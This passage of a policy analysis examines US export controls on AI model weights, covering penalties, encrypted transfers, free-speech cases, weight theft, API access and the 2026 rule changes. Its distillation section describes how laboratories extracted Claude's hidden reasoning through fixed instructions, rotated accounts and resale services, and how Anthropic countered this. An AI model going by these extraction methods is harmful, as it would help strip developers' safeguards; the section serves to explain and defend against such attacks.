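Employees are probably the best source of information about unlicensed transfers. A transfer to a customer would usually involve engineers, a sales team and perhaps a lawyer, any of whom could report it. In April 2025 senators from both parties introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report export violations a share of the fines. But a transfer between a company's own servers might involve only one or two engineers, who may not know that the law treats it as an export.

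Companies can also voluntarily disclose their own violations, and BIS's penalty guidelines halve the starting point for a fine when they do. Since 2024 the guidelines have also counted it against a company if it deliberately decides not to disclose a significant violation. Suppose a company expects a fine of $10 million if BIS discovers the violation and $5 million if the company discloses it. Disclosing lowers its expected fine only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 50 percent. The chance is probably much lower for a copied file, although the risk of prosecution would still persuade some companies to disclose.

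### Knowledge and liability

BIS can fine an exporter for sending a controlled item without a required license even if the exporter did not know it needed one. Knowledge matters more to the liability of everyone else involved, such as a cloud provider that helps a customer commit a violation.

Under the EAR, knowledge includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness when a person disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning more, so a company does not protect itself by telling its staff not to ask questions.

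The warning to cloud providers about customers from outside the listed countries shows how this would have worked. Suppose a Brazilian company's American subsidiary trained a controlled model with a US cloud provider and promised to keep the weights in the United States. If it then asked for a fast private connection to São Paulo, the provider would have had good reason to doubt the promise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that an exporter must generally investigate such signs and, if doubts remain, ask for an advisory opinion or apply for a license.

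Anyone who causes, aids or solicits a violation is liable, including individual employees and foreign companies. BIS could not easily have collected a fine from a French developer with no assets in the United States, but it could have barred the developer from receiving American goods.

To win a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted willfully, which courts generally take to mean knowing that the conduct was unlawful. Uncertainty about the published-model floor would have made willfulness difficult to prove. A developer that honestly but wrongly concluded that an open model had overtaken its own would have had a good defense to a criminal charge, though not to a civil one.

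### The penalties

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* gives the criminal maximum under ECRA as 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. The civil maximum is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure normally rises with inflation each year, but it stayed the same in 2026 because a government shutdown had stopped publication of the October 2025 price data used for the adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* (2026).

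The maximum civil penalty for an unlicensed transfer of weights would depend heavily on the value of the transaction. If a developer licensed its weights to a foreign bank for $40 million, the maximum would be $80 million, twice the price. If it copied the weights to its own server abroad, there would be no sale price to double. BIS's guidelines allow it to consider an item's market value in such cases, but the weights of closed models have no open market. If BIS used the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, the maximum would be $156 million. If it could not establish any value, the maximum would be $374,474.

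David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, has argued that the current maximum fines are too low, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. In February 2026 he also asked Congress to extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten, as Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) reported. A longer limit would be especially useful for weights, since officials might not learn of a transfer until a former employee talks about it years later.

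Losing access to chips could hurt an AI company more than a fine. BIS can deny a company's export privileges, which bars it from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR and bars others from dealing with it in such transactions. A temporary denial order lasts up to 180 days and can take effect before the company can respond. BIS can renew the order, for up to a year if the company shows a pattern of violations. After certain criminal convictions, a denial can last ten years.

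### Encrypted transfers

Some transfers of weights across a border do not count as exports at all. Section 734.18 of the EAR, reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, exempts sending, taking or storing technology that meets four conditions:

- It is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it.
- The encryption meets a federal standard, FIPS 140-2, or is at least as effective.
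- Nobody intentionally stores it in a D:5 country.

"End-to-end" means that the data stay encrypted between the sender and the intended recipient, and that no third party receives the means to decrypt them. The sender and the recipient can be the same person. Data crossing the internet do not count as stored, so routing them through a D:5 country would not matter.

In the earlier example of a laboratory that copies weights to its own server in Ireland, the copy is not an export while it stays encrypted and only the laboratory has the key. But the server must decrypt the weights to run the model, and the exemption would most likely end at that point. The exemption therefore protects backups much better than working copies. An encrypted backup abroad would also have avoided the security conditions of License Exception AIA, because a company needs an exception only for an export. But paragraph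 8 restricted where validated end users could store weights and made no exception for encrypted ones.

Under § 734.19, sending a key requires the same authorization as sending the technology, if the sender knows that the key will release it. Without that authorization, a developer could not lawfully send an encrypted model to an Emirati company and email the key afterwards. But a strong key can be as short as 32 bytes, which fits in a text message. Investigators would have to find out who sent the key, because the encrypted model would look the same whether or not the transfer was lawful.

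### Publication and free speech

Published technology falls outside the EAR, so publishing the weights ends control over them. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats encryption software in a similar way, and cites free apps posted online as a common example of software outside its rules. Publication would not excuse an earlier unlicensed export, but it would make further enforcement pointless.

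A developer that sold access to its model would have lost much of its business by publishing the weights, so most closed developers had a strong commercial reason not to avoid the controls this way. Publishing was more attractive to companies that made their money in other ways.

BIS could not simply have closed this route, because requiring a license to publish raises a free speech question that American courts considered in the 1990s but did not fully settle. At the time, the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon. In 1992 the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley mathematics graduate student, that he needed an arms export license to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995. The next year the government moved control of most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department but kept the license requirement.

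In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code, the form in which people write programs, to express ideas to each other. It therefore considered the license requirement a prior restraint, a rule that lets officials stop speech before it happens. It found the scheme unconstitutional because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and offered no review by a court. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges. Before the rehearing, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules, so the opinion never became binding precedent.

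Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. But because code also makes a computer do something, the court gave the government more room to regulate it than ordinary speech. The government had to show that its rule served a substantial interest and did not restrict more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to the district court without deciding whether the export rules on encryption passed that test.

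Both rulings apply only partly to weights. Researchers share weights to exchange scientific results and can learn about a model by analyzing them, but nobody writes the individual numbers or reads them as a programmer reads source code. Weights more closely resemble object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the *Bernstein* panel expressly left out of its ruling. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court gave object code some protection but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. A court could well treat weights the same way, protecting their publication to some degree but accepting a narrow restriction if the government had good evidence of danger.

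The diffusion framework largely avoided the First Amendment issue. Bernstein and Junger wanted to address the public, whereas a developer sending weights to one paying customer has a much weaker claim to be speaking. A rule requiring a license to publish weights would be far more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. ECRA excludes most BIS decisions from the usual route for challenging federal agencies in court, which is close to the defect the *Bernstein* panel criticized.

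### What BIS has managed with chips

BIS acknowledged in January 2025 that its controls, though effective in its view, had not entirely prevented the diversion of advanced chips to China. It has few people to enforce them. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), a conservative site's summary of reporting by The Atlantic and CBS News, reports fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them abroad. Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees, including semiconductor experts, had left in 18 months.

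The same page reports that BIS agents had joined Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's security detail, usually three or four at a time. The department acknowledged temporary assignments and cited threats against Lutnick. The number of agents is small, and nobody has shown that the assignments delayed a case. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026).

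BIS has asked Congress for $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, compared with $235 million the year before. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the request would pay for 290 more agents and raise the number of export control officers abroad from 25 to more than 65. It also includes 38 engineers to serve as expert witnesses. Prosecutors would need them to prove how many operations were used to train a model when that number is disputed.

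Fines rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. BIS imposed more than $258 million in the first six and a half months of the 2026 fiscal year, but $252 million of that came from a single settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment. The closest precedent for weights is the $95 million penalty against Cadence, whose Chinese subsidiary had supplied chip design tools, including software, to a military university through a front company. Even in that case, investigators had customer accounts and sales records to follow. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has been engaging less with industry, which would make things harder for companies that have to classify their own products.

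The Megaspeed case is the most detailed example of how BIS follows up a suspicion. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, separated from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and acquired nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products, according to Tayyar.org's Arabic summary of a New York Times investigation. It installed them in Malaysia and Indonesia, apparently to serve customers in China remotely. In September 2024 a BIS official visited its Malaysian site and found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes. American officials worried that Megaspeed might ship the equipment elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive proof.

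MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that BIS requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and carried out another check with Singaporean authorities in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. A joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments in November 2026 announced no charges against the company, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. It counted 17 defendants charged in six other chip-smuggling investigations. Megaspeed has said there is no evidence that it sent chips to China and has hired a law firm to take a census of its chips, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*.

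Singapore's own investigation of the company over suspected false declarations in server purchases was still open in November 2026, according to the Tehran Times article *Jensen Huang’s exit leaves a much bigger story unexplained*.

Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 26 months after the first site visit. A lack of evidence may not fully explain the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several other departments had supported the listing and that the decision lay with Commerce. Commerce's inspector general had opened a review of how BIS oversees advanced chips three days before the listing.

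During those 26 months, BIS had Nvidia's sales records, equipment that an inspector could count, and help from the Singaporean authorities. If the suspected transfer had been a copy of a model's weights, the inspector in Malaysia would have had nothing physical to count, and finding every file on the servers would not have ruled out a second copy in China.

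## Theft, API access and distillation: what a license cannot control

A foreign company can benefit from an American model without anyone exporting the weights to it. It can steal the weights, use the model through the developer's API, or distill it by training its own model on the original's answers. A license requirement for weights does little to prevent any of this.

### Theft and the criminal law

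A thief who sends controlled weights abroad violates the EAR, because the license requirement applies to whoever makes the export. But thieves already face prosecution under other laws, so the control on weights would mainly have given prosecutors an extra charge, with a longer maximum sentence than the others. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) gives the maximum sentences for the two trade-secret offenses.

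| Offense | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum per count |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | The defendant took a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner, knowing or intending that this would harm the owner | 10 years and $250,000 |
| Economic espionage | The defendant took a trade secret, knowing or intending that this would benefit a foreign government or its agents | 15 years and $5 million |
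| Computer fraud, for information taken for profit or worth over $5,000 | The defendant got the information by entering a computer without authorization or going beyond what the authorization allowed | 5 years for a first offense |
| Willful export violation | The defendant exported a controlled item without a license, knowing that this was unlawful | 20 years and $1 million |

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. The weights of a closed model should easily qualify. But if a developer let staff keep weights on their laptops, a jury might doubt that its measures were reasonable.

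The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, covers outsiders better than employees. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorized access merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. An engineer whose job includes opening the weights file could therefore copy it for a competitor without violating the Act's ban on exceeding authorized access, and prosecutors would have to rely on trade-secret law.

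State hackers seldom appear in American courts, so the government uses sanctions and rewards against them. In January 2025 it sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai-based hacker it linked to China's Ministry of State Security and to a breach of the Treasury's network, according to Hoy's *EE.UU sanciona a ciberactores vinculados a China*. The State Department was also offering up to $10 million for help in identifying people who attack critical infrastructure for a foreign government in violation of the Act.

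### The case of Linwei Ding

The closest recent precedent for an employee stealing model weights is the case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account. A 2025 indictment put the number at more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The charges concerned technology for training models, not model weights.

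Google would not have needed an export license to give Ding access to controlled technology. He had been a permanent resident since 2021, so the deemed export rule did not cover him.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, in 2023. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge so that he seemed to be at the office while he was in China.

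In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage counts. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a talent program backed by that government later in 2023, after that period.

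On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property." The government is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

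On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up program MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates under a 2023 law against trade-secret theft. The law reaches foreign companies that knowingly benefit from a significant theft, so the government can act without arresting anyone or proving a case to a jury. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reported that MiraclePlus denied having invested in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry threatened "necessary measures" in response, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

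A prosecution for stolen weights would probably face the same difficulty in proving intent, because an employee may copy a file first and look for a buyer afterwards. It would also come late, since a thief can send a model abroad in minutes and prosecutors did not charge Ding until March 2024, 22 months after his first upload. The threat of prison may still deter some employees, but a sentence of less than a year is a small risk for someone who expects to run a well-funded company.

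### Whether a robbed developer could be liable

BIS is unlikely to fine a developer for the export of weights that someone else stole, even though civil liability for an unlicensed export does not depend on knowledge. In an advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS (2009) cited the definition of an exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items out of the United States." A developer does not decide where a thief sends the file. Prosecutors did not charge Google in the Ding case, and the company said it had cooperated with them.

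A developer could more plausibly have been penalized for something it did before the theft. If it had stored controlled weights in Malaysia under License Exception AIA while the diffusion framework was in force, and the site did not meet the security standard, the original export would have been unlicensed whether or not anyone stole the weights, and the theft would only have revealed this. The same would have been true if the thief was a visiting foreign researcher who needed a license to see the weights.

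### Using a model without holding its weights

Whether export law applies to a customer who queries a model through an API depends largely on three advisory opinions, in which BIS answered companies' questions about cloud computing.

BIS's long-standing advice that the EAR does not cover renting out computing power comes from the January 2009 opinion. BIS also wrote there that the provider was not the exporter of data that customers produced and sent abroad, and that it did not have to ask about customers' nationality. However, sending customers controlled software or unpublished technical manuals would be an export. An American provider also still needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist missile programs in some countries, or chemical or biological weapons programs anywhere. An AI company that knowingly helped a foreign laboratory design a biological weapon through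 its API could therefore violate the EAR without exporting anything.

The January 2011 opinion "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" dealt with a cloud provider's own foreign staff. According to Burns (2013), a presentation to university research administrators, the opinion found that these employees posed no problem for the provider because the provider was not the exporter. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that the early opinions covered a narrow range of situations and put the burden of compliance on the cloud user. A developer that stored controlled weights with a cloud company would therefore have had to consider for itself who could open them.

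In November 2014 BIS addressed software that customers use online without downloading it, the closest of the three situations to an AI model behind an API. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that a foreign user who sends data to an American server and gets back the processed result has not received an export of software. Even foreign governments could use restricted encryption software this way without a license. DeButts (2014), a law firm partner, wrote that the opinion completed the guidance for companies selling online software across borders.

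But BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context," which could apply to an AI model's answers. If a model gave a user in Iran unpublished instructions for making a controlled part, the instructions might be controlled technology, even though using the model was not an export. BIS also warned in 2009 that its conclusions might not hold for different facts, and in 2014 it was considering a server in the United States. A developer that runs the model on a server in another country has already exported the weights to that server.

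The diffusion framework took the same approach. Paragraph 7 of Supplement No. 10 limited training but not API access or inference (running a finished model). An Emirati bank that would almost certainly not have received a license for the weights could still have used the same model through the developer's API. This was defensible as policy because the developer kept control of the model, but it meant that the framework restricted possession of the most capable models and not access to their capabilities.

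Companies often imposed stricter limits than the government. Under its own terms, for example, Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China. According to Mondaq, the government took a different position in a June 2026 letter that treated API access to one developer's models as an export. The three opinions remained on the BIS website.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Its supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting access abroad to chips they cannot buy, but the bill's wording is broader. If BIS controlled weights again, it could argue that sending queries to a model is remote access to its weights, and require licenses for some API customers.

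The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new authority, but has since issued its November 2026 rule on rented chips without waiting for Congress. Mondaq interprets the pending bill as a sign that legislators thought the existing statute did not cover remote access. That is useful evidence for a company challenging BIS in court, although judges usually give little weight to bills that did not pass, since Congress can also legislate to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

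A new law would not solve the problem of identifying customers. Developers already refuse customers in China, and the largest recent campaigns against developers used false accounts. If API access required a license, a developer might be fined for every disguised customer it missed, while the customer abroad would be hard to penalize.

### Training on another model's answers

To distill a strong model, a company sends it a large set of questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it with a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service. Distillers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, because it shows the steps that led there. Developers generally hide some or all of that reasoning from customers.

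In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation that it suspected came from DeepSeek, but it did not say how much. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

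In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the figures for four of them:

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | How it got the answers, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | Added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning |
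| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July | Secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Diverted requests from people using its models through outside programming tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | June to July | Rotated 273 accounts to extract reasoning and clean it for training |

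The other three were Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds. A programmer who leaves an AI agent running could produce similar traffic, so a model developer has to look for patterns across many accounts.

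The security conditions for data centers abroad would not have stopped these campaigns either. If each exchange returned 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's peak would have been about 35,000 tokens a second, twice the rate at which BIS's six-month test required a narrow API for a one-terabyte model. But the distillers were already using a narrow API. BIS designed the test to keep the weights from leaking, not to limit what customers could learn from the model's answers.

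On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction. They also wrote that many of the companies had used "transfer stations," gray-market services that resell access and hide the customer's location.

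Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek released the original V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. Their list for Moonshot AI also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published openly. The advisory is good evidence that the government considers the practice widespread, but weaker evidence about any particular model.

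### How much the distillers gain

The agencies concluded that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' development. They wrote that it significantly shortened development and cut costs, and that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of data acquired this way. They did not estimate how much time or money any company had saved. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the disclosures also do not measure the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector.

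Independent evaluations measure how far Chinese models trail the frontier, but not how much distillation has narrowed the gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, according to the National Law Review. In July it judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. Effective distillation would shorten the gap, but so would skilled researchers, open publication and access to chips.

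At 1,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 150 billion tokens, or 1 percent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. Nobody could build a frontier model from that alone, but companies can use such data late in training, when a small amount can change a model's behavior considerably.

Academic experiments support both the doubts and the worry about distillation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style and closed little of the gap on tasks that the training examples did not cover. Reasoning seems to transfer better. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with reasoning taken from a Google model, and it beat OpenAI's o1-preview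 on competition mathematics. However, the starting model was already strong, and they also made it think for longer before answering. Distillation probably helps most when a company has a capable model but lacks good examples of a particular skill, which is roughly the position of the companies that Anthropic named.

### What can slow distillation

Export law gives little control over distillation, because a model's answers are not weights and the distiller trains new weights of its own. The diffusion framework's provision on data from other models would not have applied in the Alibaba example, because about 1 percent of a training run like V3's is far below the provision's ten percent threshold.

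Other laws apply to parts of this conduct. A distiller breaks its contract with the developer, but suing a company in China over terms of service is slow and may not recover any money. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the networks use false identities and stolen payment methods, which could support fraud charges against the people who run them. Trade-secret law is harder to apply to answers that a developer sells to the public, but it might cover reasoning that the developer conceals and a distiller tricks the model into revealing.

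Technical measures have shown the clearest results so far. On 12 October Anthropic said distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic had stopped new accounts from editing Claude's earlier messages, tightened limits on accounts that kept trying, begun charging for some blocked requests, and banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours. It put wrongly blocked requests at under 0.1 percent, but acknowledged that some developers had to update their software and that it had turned away significant revenue.

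These figures come from Anthropic, which can count only the extraction it detects. The company expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, and said it had not yet faced a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around the new defenses. If a tenfold cut applied proportionally to exchanges, a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still yield about 15 million of them, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to three companies together in February.

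Distillers can also move to another provider. Zhipu tried to distill cyber skills from Claude Fable 5, found its safeguards too effective, and switched to an older Claude model and another laboratory's model. Such switching supports the agencies' recommendation that developers, cloud platforms and resellers share information about suspicious accounts.

The agencies also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data they collect is less useful. Anthropic had tried something similar with Fable 5 but abandoned it in June after researchers criticized it (WinBuzzer, 2026). Customers flagged by mistake could have received worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic now tells users when it sends a flagged request to a less capable model, which is fairer to them but also alerts distillers that they have been detected.

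The table sets out which law applies to each route and what might work where a license does not.

| Route | Law that applies | Measure that could work |
|---|---|---|
| An employee copies the weights | Trade-secret law, and export law if BIS controls the weights | Few people able to copy weights, a second person's approval for each copy, and sanctions on companies that benefit |
| A hacker steals the weights | Computer-crime and trade-secret law, seldom enforceable against state hackers | Stronger security at every site, including the developer's own laboratory, with government help against leading states |
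| A foreign customer uses the API | The developer's terms; under the three BIS opinions, generally not export law | Identity checks and monitoring by the developer; a clear statute if the government wants to license access |
| A competitor distills the model | The developer's terms, and possibly fraud or trade-secret law | Hidden reasoning, limits on suspicious accounts, and information shared between providers |

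## Working out which rules apply since the framework was withdrawn

When BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion framework, it said the framework burdened companies, strained relations with countries in the "second tier," and "stifled American innovation," according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). These reasons had little to do with model weights. The pressure to withdraw the framework had come mostly from chip sellers and countries that buy chips. Nvidia and AMD argued that limits on American chips would push buyers toward China, as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported, and the European Commission welcomed the decision.

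Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the framework until BIS formally rescinded it. BIS also promised a Federal Register notice confirming the rescission and a later replacement rule, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). Neither the notice nor the replacement rule appeared for eighteen months.

An instruction to officials does not repeal a regulation, so during those eighteen months a developer that copied a controlled model to its own server in Ireland still legally needed a license or a license exception. BIS generally has five years to bring a case, and removing the entry from the control list does not automatically excuse earlier violations. Prosecution is very unlikely, however, because BIS had publicly announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access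 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS as writing in November 2026 that the framework "has never been enforced."

The older chip controls stayed in force, but companies could not always tell what those controls covered. The framework had added some earlier BIS guidance to the regulations, and Morrison Foerster notes that the withdrawal announcement left it unclear whether those additions still applied.

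### The guidance of May 2025 and the chip rule of January 2026

BIS published three papers alongside the announcement, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarizes:

- The first warned that using advanced Chinese-designed chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, risked violating the EAR, because their makers had probably used American technology without a license.
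- The second was a policy statement on training AI models for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Supplying chips or services to a cloud provider for such training was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses, and a foreign company that did the training could end up on the Entity List.
- The third advised exporters on how to spot buyers who might divert chips.

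Only the second paper came close to addressing model weights. It covered the computing power used to train a model and the model's possible uses, but it did not restrict who could hold the finished weights.

In January 2026 BIS began considering licenses for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China case by case. Under the rule as printed in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States, and production for China could not take factory capacity away from American orders. The Chinese buyer also had to screen its customers so that prohibited parties could not use the chips remotely.

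This change could make stolen weights easier to run in China. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. A single server with eight H200s can just hold the one-terabyte model from earlier sections, so a thief in China who could buy them legally would need one server instead of two.

### What the November 2026 rule removed and kept

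BIS released the replacement, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors," in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS normally writes its own rules, and WilmerHale read the phrase as a sign that government departments had disagreed about whether to issue this one.

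The table combines the accounts of Holland & Knight and Morrison Foerster.

| Provision | What it did | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 | Put advanced closed weights on the control list | Removed |
| § 734.9(l) | Extended American law to weights trained abroad on controlled chips | Removed |
| License Exception AIA | Allowed exports of chips and weights to companies from listed countries | Removed |
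| License Exception LPP | Allowed small quantities of chips to most countries | Removed |
| Data center validated end user | Approved data center companies in advance | Removed |
| Worldwide license requirement for chips | Required a license or exception for every destination | Replaced by controls on particular countries and uses |
| License Exception ACM | Allowed exports to manufacturers for chip production | Kept |
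| § 734.9(h) | Extended American law to advanced chips made abroad, wherever they are | Kept |

BIS withdrew the framework and also abolished the validated end user program for data centers, which it had created earlier, in October 2024. The current rules are therefore not simply those of 2024. The security standard in Supplement No. 10 had legal force only through AIA and validated end user status, so it no longer binds anyone.

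BIS kept § 734.9(h), so an advanced chip made in Taiwan with American tools remains subject to the EAR in a data center in France or Malaysia, and the new restrictions on data centers depend on that. But BIS no longer treats weights trained on such a chip as a product of American technology, so training a model in France on Nvidia chips no longer by itself brings a French developer's weights under American law.

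BIS gave reasons for its 2026 interim final rule much like those behind the framework. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and shifts in the global military balance. Similar fears led BIS to conclude in 2025 that it had to control both chips and weights, but in 2026 it relied on chip controls alone.

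### The new control on data centers

Section 744.24 requires a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data center anywhere abroad if the exporter knows that the site provides a large amount of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The limit is 12,000,000 TPP, added up across all the chips these companies can access. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

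National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the limit into numbers of chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, as do five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 newer chips each. The framework's exception for small orders allowed more than twice as much, 26.9 million TPP a year, but it measured shipments to a buyer, not the computing power a data center rents out.

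At theoretical peak speed, 758 H100s perform about 6.5 × 10^22 operations a day. Training a model with 10^26 operations on them would take more than four years. A model like DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24, would need about 51 days at peak speed or 100 days at half of it. The limit therefore rules out frontier training but still allows training an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3, which surprised American developers at the end of 2024.

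The limit constrains running finished models much less. At sixteen H100s per copy, a Chinese company just under the limit could run 47 copies of a trillion-parameter model at once. Section 744.24 applies the same way no matter whose weights the company runs.

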